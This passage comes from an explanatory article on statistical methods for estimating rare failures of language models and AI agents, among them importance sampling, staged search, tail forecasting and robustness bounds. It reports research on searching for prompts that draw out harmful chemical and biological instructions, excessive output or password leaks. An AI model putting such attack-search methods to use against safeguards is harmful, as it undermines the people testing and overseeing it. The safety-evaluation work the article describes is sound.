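Yang and colleagues explain why long outputs are harder. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and an output's weight is the product of one ratio per token. Suppose each ratio is equally likely to be 0.9 or 1.1. The average weight stays at 1, but after n tokens the average squared weight is 1.01ⁿ. Dividing the number of runs by this figure gives roughly the equivalent number of plain runs. The figure is a tolerable 2.7 after 100 tokens but about 21,000 after 1,000 tokens, so 21,000 runs of that length would give about as much information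 as one plain run.

An altered model may also keep producing the same few kinds of failure because they are easy to find. It then rarely produces other kinds, which get very large weights when they do appear. The estimate can therefore be poor even when many of the samples are failures.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids these ratios by sampling only from the original model. The method pauses generation partway through the answers, copies partial answers that seem to be heading for a failure, and drops some of the rest. It adjusts the weights so that each group of similar partial answers keeps the same total probability.

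Suppose the model has started 1,000 answers, each with a weight of 0.001, and ten of them, with a combined weight of 1%, look dangerous. The method replaces those ten with 500 copies, each with a weight of 0.00002, and the model finishes them. If 50 of the copies end in failure and none of the other answers do, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.00002 = 0.1%. Without the copying, the evaluator would have expected to see about one failure.

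Liu and colleagues use the model's internal activity to decide which partial answers look dangerous. They prove that the estimate is right on average however the method groups these answers, though poor grouping makes it less precise. They can also reuse the samples if the definition of failure changes, whereas a model altered to produce one kind of failure may rarely produce another.

### Reaching a failure in stages

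Subset simulation, which engineers introduced in 2001, reaches a rare failure through a series of less severe events. If F₁ contains all the moderately bad outcomes, F₂ the worse ones among them, and so on up to the failure F_m, then

P(F_m) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(F_m | F_{m−1})

If an event is reached through six steps, each with a 10% probability once the previous step has been reached, its overall probability is one in a million. If all the runs were independent, about 5,400 runs per step, or 32,400 in total, would estimate that probability to within 10%, compared with 100 million runs to estimate it directly. Real runs within a step resemble one another, so the reduction is smaller.

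In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) built RareTrap, a tool that applies this method to prompts. One behaviour they studied is over-generation, in which a model wastes computing power by producing 20,000 tokens or more in response to a short prompt.

1. RareTrap turns a list of random numbers into a prompt of 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of a small "surrogate" model. This defines a probability distribution over prompts.
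2. It sends 1,000 of these prompts to the tested model and records the length of each response.
3. It keeps the 100 prompts with the longest responses. The shortest of these responses sets the next threshold.
4. It makes small random changes to the kept prompts and accepts a change only if the response still passes the threshold. It continues until it has a new set of 1,000.
5. It repeats this until the threshold reaches 20,000 tokens, then multiplies the probabilities.

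For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. In the last set, 33.5% of responses reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimate was 0.1³ × 0.335, or about one prompt in 3,000. This took 3,700 prompts. Plain sampling with the same number would have found about one such response. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort, the estimate was 1.3%. In nearly all of these cases, the model used its entire allowance on hidden reasoning and returned no text.

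Both figures depend heavily on the prompts. One of Nvidia's Nemotron models over-generated on 54.5% of prompts when it served as its own surrogate, but on only 0.9% when the surrogate was a small Qwen model. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which changes what that model's rate measures. Eshra and colleagues ask readers to treat their results as controlled reference measures, "not as estimates of deployment prevalence".

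Comparisons between models that receive the same prompts are more useful. Eshra and colleagues tested two recent open models, from Nvidia and Qwen, with two surrogates. One model did worse on over-generation with both surrogates, and the other did worse on repetitive responses with both. However, the size of the gap varied. On repetition, it was about 1.2-fold with one surrogate and sevenfold with the other.

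The evidence for RareTrap's accuracy is good but limited. In four cases common enough to measure by plain sampling, its average over five runs fell within the 95% confidence interval. Eshra and colleagues make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer behaviour. The method also assumes that a prompt always gets the same response. This was true of the open models but not of the two frontier models, where a prompt could pass a threshold by luck.

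#### Failures without warning signs

Working in stages suits response length, because a prompt that gets a fairly long response may be a small change away from one that gets a longer response. It suits sudden failures less well. If a purchasing agent pays a fraudster only when an invoice contains one particular phrase, similar invoices will look harmless, and the search may never reach the bad one. Yang and colleagues found this kind of problem in another method that moves by small changes, which could estimate fairly common events but found no examples of events with verified probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

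A search that finds no failures may then report a probability of zero, which could be dangerously wrong. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, examine how to score such estimates. If the true probability is q and the estimate is p, one common loss is

loss = q/p − ln(q/p) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so a single zero makes the average loss infinite. Parulekar and Liu propose a version of the loss that stays finite at zero and lets the evaluator choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates.

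In their tests on very small models, the best method depended on how heavily underestimates were penalized relative to overestimates. Their own staged method often had the lowest loss when the two counted about equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates counted for much more. A company deciding whether to give an agent access to its bank account might reasonably prefer the older method, even though its estimates are less accurate.

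### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

Evaluators can also forecast failures too rare to appear in their tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model responds to it with the harmful behaviour. This probability is informative even when no sampled response is harmful. They then forecast how high the riskiest prompt's elicitation probability will be when users send many more prompts.

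Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large or small values, suggests that under fairly general conditions the highest values follow one of a few patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one in which

log(−log Q(n)) = c − b · log n

for constants b and c. On suitable axes this is a straight line, which they fit to the ten riskiest prompts in the evaluation and extend to larger n.

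Suppose one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶. The exponent shrinks by a quarter, from 8 to 6, with ten times as many prompts. If it shrinks by a quarter with each further tenfold increase, it will be 4.5 for one prompt in 10,000 and about 3.4 for one in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts would then have roughly a one-in-2,400 chance of producing a harmful response, although an evaluator who tested 1,000 prompts would probably have seen no harmful responses.

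Jones and colleagues tested this kind of estimation on Claude models, using prompts that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From as few as 100 prompts, they forecast how risky the riskiest of up to 90,000 would be. When they used 900 prompts to forecast 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value.

Across all settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones. The lower rate is an advantage because an underestimate could lead a company to release an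 unsafe system.

#### What later work changed

To save computation, most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, although a model could give the same instructions in many other words. Angell and colleagues instead estimated the probability of any harmful answer. They used 30% of their 7,725 rewritten requests to forecast the worst risk among the other 70%, and reported that the forecasts were reliable. The random split could put rewrites of the same request in both groups, so this was probably an easier test than forecasting risk on new topics.

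Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, had less success with the original forecast. They used real WildChat prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models.

They trace the error to three main sources:

forecast − actual ≈ T + C − G

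T is chance error in the highest evaluation scores, which usually makes the forecast slightly too high. C arises when the tail curves away from a straight line, and it may make the forecast too high or too low. G arises when the evaluation misses a rare kind of prompt that appears in deployment, and it always makes the forecast too low.

G is the most worrying for the purchasing agent. Suppose one seller in 10,000 sends a forged payment confirmation that nearly always fools the agent. An evaluation with 1,000 random sellers has a 90% chance of including no such forger, but the company's 50,000 orders a year would include about five. A line fitted to the other sellers would not predict these forgers. Jones and colleagues also assume that evaluation and deployment draw from the same distribution, so their forecasts do not allow for fraudsters who change their methods.

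### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum address the problem by changing the model as well as testing it. During training, they repeatedly split a set of prompts at random into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set. They use the small set to forecast the highest risks in the large one, measure the squared error of the forecast, and adjust the model to reduce that error.

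A test of this method used Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, in a game where it had to keep a password secret. The evaluation sets had 44 prompts and usually contained none of the strongest attacks, while the deployment sets had 891 and usually contained at least one. Training with this method reduced the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60, compared with less than 6 for training the model only to be safer.

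In a second test, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps, and a rare kind of layout had many of them. Training for predictability reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of 14, compared with 15 from training the agent to do the task well. After a statistical correction to both sets of forecasts, however, the factors were 52 for predictability training and 26 for task training.

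A model can become more predictable by becoming consistently bad. This happened when Schwarzer and Niekum removed their safeguards and kept the same split of the prompts throughout. The forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking a password rose from about 11% to over 50%. They therefore block the part of each update that would improve the forecast by making a response riskier. With this safeguard, the highest leak probability fell by about 40 orders of magnitude, roughly as much as with ordinary safety training.

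The researchers found a fall that large only for the first token of the response, whose probability they could calculate exactly. The model might have learned to reveal the password later instead. To check, they sampled 8,064 longer responses from a larger Qwen model before and after training. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them and the trained version in none. This is reassuring, but by the rule of three it shows only that the trained model's leak rate in such responses is below about 0.04%.

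The results on real prompts were more modest. The first attempts to train on toxic WildChat prompts ruined the models' responses. Gentler training kept the responses normal and cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 3. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

A developer who trains a model this way also loses some independent evidence, because the model has been trained partly to satisfy the forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum recommend checking the forecast against measurements not used in training.

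### Which randomness the estimates cover

Whether the purchasing agent loses money depends on its circumstances, on the exact words it reads and on its own random choices. If x is the text it reads and ω now stands for the rest of the world, the probability of a loss is

P(loss) = Σ_ω P_G(ω) · Σ_x P(x | ω) · P(loss | x, ω)

The last factor covers the randomness in the agent's outputs. Most of the studies vary only the outputs or the prompts.

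| Study | Varies outputs | Varies prompts | Varies the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Yes | In a separate analysis | No |
| Yang and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | No | No |
| Eshra and colleagues | Frontier models only | Yes | No |
| Parulekar and Liu | No | Yes | No |
| Jones and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Schwarzer and Niekum | Yes | Yes | Grid layouts only |

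Extra precision about one source of randomness does not make up for ignoring another. Suppose the agent always loses money when fraud and an outage coincide, which happens in 0.1% of worlds, and never otherwise. An evaluator who runs it 1,000 times in each of 100 random worlds has a 90% chance of seeing no loss in 100,000 runs. Running it once in each of 100,000 random worlds would produce about 100 losses. Better sampling of the agent's words would not help the first evaluator, because the losses depend only on the world.

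Importance sampling is in some ways easier to apply to an agent's environment than to the text it writes. The evaluator who declared P_G knows the probability of an outage exactly, and can make outages more common while the agent behaves as usual. The agent's own probabilities then cancel out of the weight, however many tokens it writes. That is why the stratified test of the purchasing agent needed only four weights. But if the environment can change at every step, for example because a payment service may fail, the weights can again become unstable over a long run.

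Conversations are harder because the other party reacts. Angell and colleagues outline an extension, left for future work, in which a simulated user replies to the altered model and the weight is the product of the model's ratios over all its turns. Any flaws in the simulated user would affect the estimate, and the extra turns would make the weights less stable.

The method of Liu and colleagues would avoid those ratios, but copying a half-finished agent run means copying everything the agent has affected. If the agent has just sent a payment, each copy needs its own account balance, its own seller who remembers the conversation, and its own clock. A good simulator can save and restore all of these, but a live bank or a human seller cannot be copied. The staged method and extrapolation both need a score that rises as the agent gets closer to failure, and it is not obvious how to score an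 agent that is about to trust the wrong person.

The number of runs required is another obstacle. RareTrap's 3,700 prompts are few for a method that measures rare events, but far more than the five runs per model in Vending-Bench 2. An evaluator might have to split a long run into shorter parts and estimate the chance of moving from one part to the next, which adds assumptions about what the agent carries over between parts.

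None of these studies estimates the probability of a rare failure over a long run in which tools change and other parties respond. Anyone who tries could first test the faster method on small losses that happen about once in a thousand orders, since plain sampling can measure these to within 10% in about 100,000 runs. If the faster method's estimate doesn't match that measurement, the company should not rely on the method for losses that happen once in a million orders.

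## Rare events that the generator leaves out

A fraudster who forges the payment service's confirmation emails could fool the purchasing agent every time. If the evaluator never thought of this, the generator gives forgeries a probability of zero, and a billion simulated orders would not contain one. Importance sampling wouldn't help either, because even if someone added forgeries to the stress distribution, each would have a weight of P(ω)/Q(ω) = 0, and the losses they caused would add nothing to the estimate.

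Let m be the share of real orders that fall outside the generator's support, the set of worlds to which it gives any probability. If the generator is right about the orders inside its support, the real loss rate is

R = (1 − m) · R_G + m · R_out

where R_G is the simulated loss rate and R_out is the rate among the missing orders. Simulated runs provide no information about m or R_out. But R_out cannot exceed 100%, so R is at most R_G + m, and the evaluator can estimate m from real orders. If the generator could have produced every one of 3,000 randomly chosen orders, the rule of three puts m below 0.1%.

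An agent with a simulated loss rate of 0.02% could then have a real rate of 0.12%, six times as high. The check also relies on someone noticing that an order doesn't fit, so it can miss successful forgeries, which look like ordinary payments.

### Where the data run out

A generator that draws only from recorded losses gives zero probability to any loss bigger than the largest on record. In *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation*, Huang, Lam and Liu (2024) estimated the chance that the sum of many independent random amounts exceeds a high threshold, which was about one in 100,000. They then cut off the top 0.1% of the distribution from which each amount came. When that distribution had a heavy tail, meaning that huge values are rare but not negligible, the new estimate missed nearly all of the original probability. It missed much less when the distribution had a light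 tail, as the normal distribution does.

With a light tail, an extreme total usually comes from many somewhat high amounts, which are common in the data, whereas with a heavy tail it usually comes from one enormous amount. A ruinous year for the purchasing company could likewise come from hundreds of small overcharges or from a single forged invoice for $500,000. An evaluator can learn a lot about the overcharges from last year's records, but almost nothing about the invoice.

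Collecting more data helps surprisingly little. For sums of 100 amounts and a target probability of about one in ten million, the middle half of the estimates from 10,000 light-tailed observations fell within roughly 50% of the true value. With 100 million observations from the heavier-tailed distributions, more than three quarters of the estimates were still close to zero. Bootstrap intervals, which gauge error by resampling the data, were far too narrow. Extrapolating from the largest values helped somewhat but could introduce bias. A standard measure of tail heaviness did identify the cases prone to unreliable estimates, so an evaluator can use it to tell when to distrust an estimate.

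### Whether a wrong generator gives a bound

Results from a poorly calibrated generator can be too high or too low, although Duffey treats them as bounds. In his two-regime example, the 95% interval for the aggressive policy's violation probability is 7.70% to 7.92%, but this covers only simulation error. If the chance of a shift is really 1% or 3% per step instead of the assumed 2%, the violation probability is far below or far above that interval.

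An evaluator could try to get a true upper bound by making every assumption pessimistic, but it isn't always obvious which assumption is pessimistic. Suppose the agent freezes all payments once an outage has lasted an hour, and pays by bank transfer only during shorter outages. An evaluator who assumes, to be safe, that every outage lasts a day will see no transfers.

If the evaluator can't calculate the weights for a sampler that concentrates on known hazards, Duffey would treat the unweighted results as "conservative upper bounds". But the true failure rate can be higher. Suppose hazards A and B each occur in 1% of real orders, but the sampler includes A in 50% of its runs and B in 0.1%, because the evaluator expected A to be the dangerous one. If the agent always fails in B and never fails otherwise, the unweighted failure rate is 0.1% when the true rate is 1%.

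The unweighted rate is an upper bound only if the sampler draws the failing worlds at least as often as they really occur. Probabilities add up to one, so a sampler that draws some worlds more often than they occur must draw others less often, and these are often the ordinary ones. In the stratified test of the purchasing agent, ordinary orders made up 25% of the runs but 93.1% of real orders. If the agent's only fault were to misread the price on one ordinary order in a thousand, the unweighted loss rate would be just over a quarter of the true rate.

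If the base distribution is right, the evaluator can get a valid bound without weights by drawing a known share λ of the runs from it and the rest from the hazard sampler. Every world then appears at least λ times as often as it really occurs, so the true failure rate is at most the unweighted rate divided by λ. With λ = ½, hazard B appears in 0.55% of runs, and the bound is 1.1%, just above the true 1%. If no run fails, this bound is no tighter than the one from the base runs alone, but the evaluator may still find something to fix in the hazard runs.

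### Confident estimates that are too low

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2021) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that even when the weights are calculated correctly, a sampler can miss a whole group of failures while its own error estimate looks fine. Their work concerns self-driving cars and other autonomous systems that evaluators can test only as black boxes.

For example, suppose prices follow a normal distribution, and the purchasing agent loses money when they are at least 4 standard deviations above average or at least 3.6 below it. The true probability of a loss is 0.0032% + 0.0159%, or about 0.019%. A sampler that has found only the high-price failures will draw prices from around 4 standard deviations above average. In 10,000 runs, it will almost certainly never draw a price below the lower threshold, so its weighted estimate will be about 0.0032%, one sixth of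 the true value, with an estimated error of only about 2%. More runs would reduce the estimated error but barely change the estimate.

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over infinitely many repetitions is correct. A longer version of *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) points out that unbiasedness does not protect against a wrong estimate. In the price example, the average is correct only because of draws so improbable that no evaluator will ever see one.

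Arief and colleagues also showed the problem in an experiment with two separate groups of failures. One common method, cross-entropy, repeatedly moves its sampling distribution towards the failures it has found. In its simplest form, it found only one group and gave estimates about 50% too low, although its reported error was below 5% in most settings. A splitting method, which reaches failures in stages as RareTrap does, gave estimates 30–40% too low. Cross-entropy did well when it could sample around two centres instead of one, but an evaluator with a black-box system may not know how many centres to use.

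#### What an efficiency certificate promises

To rule out such errors, Arief and colleagues look for methods with an efficiency certificate. This is a proof that the estimate p̂ of a probability p satisfies

P(|p̂ − p| > εp) ≤ δ

with a number of runs that grows at most like a power of log(1/p). With ε = 10% and δ = 5%, the estimate is within 10% of the truth at least 95% of the time. If p falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, plain sampling needs 1,000 times as many runs. But log(1/p) only doubles, so a certified method might need two or four times as many.

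Proving this for a black-box system is difficult, so they propose a relaxed certificate that rules out only serious underestimates:

P(p̂ < (1 − ε)p) ≤ δ

The estimate may be much too high, but it is rarely much too low. Their method, Deep-PrAE, achieves this in four steps.

1. Any existing sampler generates worlds, and the evaluator records which ones made the system fail.
2. The method assumes that if a world causes a failure, any world that is more extreme in every respect does too. A safe run therefore clears all milder worlds. If the agent copes with a $2,000 order in a five-hour outage, it must also cope with smaller orders in shorter outages.
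3. A neural network learns the boundary between failing and safe worlds. The method then adjusts the network's threshold until it calls a world safe only if a safe run has cleared it. Everything else counts as a possible failure.
4. The method finds the likeliest world in each part of this failure region and samples around all of them, using importance weights.

In the test with two groups of failures, Deep-PrAE's upper and lower bounds contained the true value every time, even though it had started from the flawed cross-entropy samples. A second test simulated an automated car following a human driver who changed speed at random. To check whether the crash probability was below one in 100 million, Deep-PrAE needed 1,000 runs and about 400 seconds, compared with an estimated 3.7 months for plain sampling. However, the true crash probability is unknown, and Arief and colleagues say this test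 only comes close to meeting the assumption in step 2.

An AI agent may not meet that assumption. The agent that freezes payments after an hour is safe in a day-long outage but at risk in a ten-minute one. The method also treats each world as either safe or failing, but an agent built on a language model may succeed on one run and fail on another in the same world, unless the world includes the agent's random choices.

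The certificate also requires the evaluator to know the distribution of conditions. The original proof assumes a normal distribution, and Arief and colleagues extend it to most light-tailed distributions, for which missing tail data do the least harm. If the generator left out forged confirmations, a certified estimate of the purchasing agent's losses would still leave them out.

### The worst case over nearby distributions

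An evaluator who doubts the generator can ask for the worst result over every distribution close to it. This approach is called distributional robustness:

R_rob(π) = max of Q(failure | π) over all Q with D(Q, P_G) ≤ ρ

D measures the distance between distributions, and the radius ρ is how far the true distribution might be from the generator's. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025), a conceptual paper on AI agents that run operations such as supply chains, recommends choosing the policy whose worst case is least bad.

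One common choice for D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ Q(ω) ln(Q(ω)/P(ω)). If a failure has probability p under the generator, its highest probability q within the radius solves

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = ρ

With p = 0.1% and ρ = 0.01, q is about 0.8%, or eight times p. This is still too low for the purchasing agent if fraudsters wait for outages, because the real loss rate is then 1%. In that case, the true distribution of fraud and outages has a divergence of about 0.0175 from the independent generator, so a radius of 0.02 would include it and give a worst case of about 1.2%.

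No finite radius helps with forged confirmations. If P(ω) is zero and Q(ω) is not, their ratio is infinite, so Q lies infinitely far from P, and the event's probability stays at zero whatever the radius. This result depends on the order of the two distributions, because the divergence isn't symmetric. With P and Q swapped, a radius of 0.01 lets an event's probability rise from zero to 1 − e^(−0.01), or about 1%. But this limit is the same for every missing event, so it is a uniform allowance for whatever the generator leaves out.

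#### Moving probability to new worlds

The Wasserstein distance measures how much probability has to move and how far, so distributions within a given distance, or radius, of the original can include worlds to which the original gives no probability. Suppose 1% of orders fall in a four-hour outage, the longest on record, and the agent pays by bank transfer only once an outage has lasted 24 hours. Moving an order from a four-hour outage to a 24-hour one covers a distance of 20 hours. A radius of 0.02 hours therefore allows up to 0.02/20 = 0.1% of orders to involve a bank transfer, although none on record did.

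The evaluator has to decide how far apart two worlds are. Outages can be compared in hours, but the distance between an honest seller and a forger has no natural unit. With a radius of 0.01, setting that distance at 1 allows 1% of sellers to be forgers, while setting it at 10 allows only 0.1%. The method also can't move probability to a world the generator can't describe. For example, a generator that records only prices, outages and whether goods arrive can't represent a forged email.

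Dai and colleagues also mention considering every distribution with certain fixed averages, such as the mean and variance, which needs no radius. With the mean and variance fixed, the probability of a loss at least ten standard deviations above the mean is at most 1/101, or about 1%, whatever the distribution's shape. But a short record of heavy-tailed losses can greatly underestimate their variance.

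#### Choosing the radius

For a failure with an initial probability of 0.1%, Kullback–Leibler radii of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 give worst-case probabilities of about 0.3%, 0.8% and 3.7%. The choice of radius therefore matters as much as many of the assumptions it is meant to guard against. Dai and colleagues treat this choice as a calibration problem and suggest basing the radius on past periods of stress.

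The purchasing agent shows the difficulty. The distribution of fraud and outages in a shortage has a divergence of about 0.25 from the normal one. With a radius of 0.25, the normal loss rate of 0.04% could rise to about 6%, four times the agent's actual loss rate of 1.54% in a shortage. This is because the set of distributions within that radius includes not only the shortage but also distributions in which nearly all the change goes into the one combination that costs money. If the company has never had a shortage, it also has no stress period to calibrate on. Dai and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting the ordinary and worst-case results side by side, so that managers can see how much depends on the radius.

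### Adding danger to recorded traffic

Evaluators of self-driving cars have combined recorded conditions with adversarial events and measured the gain. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, simulated highway traffic from driving records collected in Michigan. Every second, each surrounding car chooses one of 33 manoeuvres, with the same frequencies as real drivers in that situation. At critical moments, the simulator identifies the car that poses the greatest danger to the tested vehicle and scores each of its possible manoeuvres:

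criticality = recorded frequency × estimated chance of a crash

The simulator then usually picks that car's manoeuvre with a probability proportional to the manoeuvre's criticality, and sometimes follows the recorded frequencies as before. It alters less than 2% of the manoeuvres near the tested vehicle, and importance weights correct for the changes.

Feng and colleagues tested two simulated driving systems. To estimate the first system's crash rate to within about 30%, they needed 87,400 short drives instead of 43.9 million, a 500-fold reduction. For the second, they needed 23,200 instead of 141 million, a 6,000-fold reduction. The weighted crash rates matched those in unaltered traffic, both overall and for each type of crash.

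The weights were essential. Without them, the second system's crash rate was about one in 22 drives. With them, it was an estimated one crash per 1.54 million miles, or about one in 6.2 million drives. The unweighted rate was an upper bound in this case, as Duffey's rule says, but it was almost 300,000 times the weighted estimate.

Despite the added danger, the simulated traffic contains no new kinds of event. A manoeuvre that never appears in the records has a criticality of zero, so no simulated car performs it. The records cover only dry highways in daylight, at speeds of 20 to 40 metres per second. The simulated cars also never brake harder than 4 metres per second squared, about half of what a real car can reach on a dry road, so the tested systems never had to react to a full emergency stop.

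This also affects Feng and colleagues' conclusion that the second system is safer than human drivers, who average 479,000 miles between highway accidents in the United States. That national average presumably includes driving in rain and darkness, while the system's better figure comes entirely from good conditions.

### Adding worlds that the record lacks

Incident reports are the most obvious place to find conditions that a generator leaves out. Dai and colleagues cite a recall by the self-driving company Waymo, disclosed in December 2025, over software that could make its cars pass stopped school buses. A generator built from highway traffic contains no stopped school buses, and a single report is enough to show that it should include them if the cars also drive in towns.

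Incident reports cover only what has happened and what someone chose to disclose. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a rule for roughly estimating what is missing. The chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of incidents. If a record of 200 frauds contains 12 methods that appeared only once, about 6% of future frauds will use a method not on the list. The rule assumes that fraudsters keep choosing methods as they did before, so the real share is probably higher.

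Experts can add conditions that no one has recorded. Asking them only for the probability of each condition on a list will improve the estimates but won't add any missing conditions, so it makes sense to ask first what the list leaves out. People with different jobs are likely to notice different gaps. An accountant may think of forged confirmations, while an engineer may think of a payment that goes through twice.

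Evaluators can also combine stressors already on the list. If every test case contains only one, the damaging combination of fraud and an outage never appears. With 20 stressors that are each either on or off, there are 190 pairs and more than a million full combinations. One run can include many pairs, so eight well-chosen runs are enough to cover every pair in all four on/off settings. In practice, the evaluator would need many more than eight, because an agent may stop at the first problem and never reach the second, and its behaviour varies from run to run. Combining stressors also can't produce one that isn't on the list.

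#### Starting from the disaster

In reverse stress testing, evaluators start with a disaster and work out what could cause it. British regulators began requiring it of banks after the 2008 financial crisis. For the purchasing company, the disaster might be losing $500,000 in a week. If no order may exceed $5,000, the company would have to lose money on at least 100 orders. It places 1,000 orders a week and loses money on 0.19% of them, or about two on average. If the losses were independent, they would practically never reach 100 in a week.

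The disaster must therefore have a common cause. Someone might change a regular supplier's bank details in the company's records, or a software update might make the agent accept any confirmation it receives. A generator that draws each order separately includes neither possibility, and running it for longer would not reveal the omission. Adaptive stress testing looks for the causes of failures, but only among the disturbances already in the simulator.

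People still have to think of the causes, so the method is only as good as their imagination and knowledge of the system. But some remedies don't depend on a complete list of causes. For example, a weekly limit of $50,000 on irreversible payments would cap the loss from them whatever the cause.

An evaluator who adds new worlds to the generator still has to decide how much probability to give them. Incident reports rarely record how many transactions went well, and experts asked about something that has never happened are largely guessing. It may be more useful to work out how common the new worlds would have to be to change a decision. If the agent loses money on half of all orders with a forged confirmation, forgeries would double its 0.19% loss rate if they affected 0.38% of orders, or 190 of the 50,000 it places each year. The company may not know whether to expect two forgeries a year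 or twenty, but it may be fairly sure it would notice 190.
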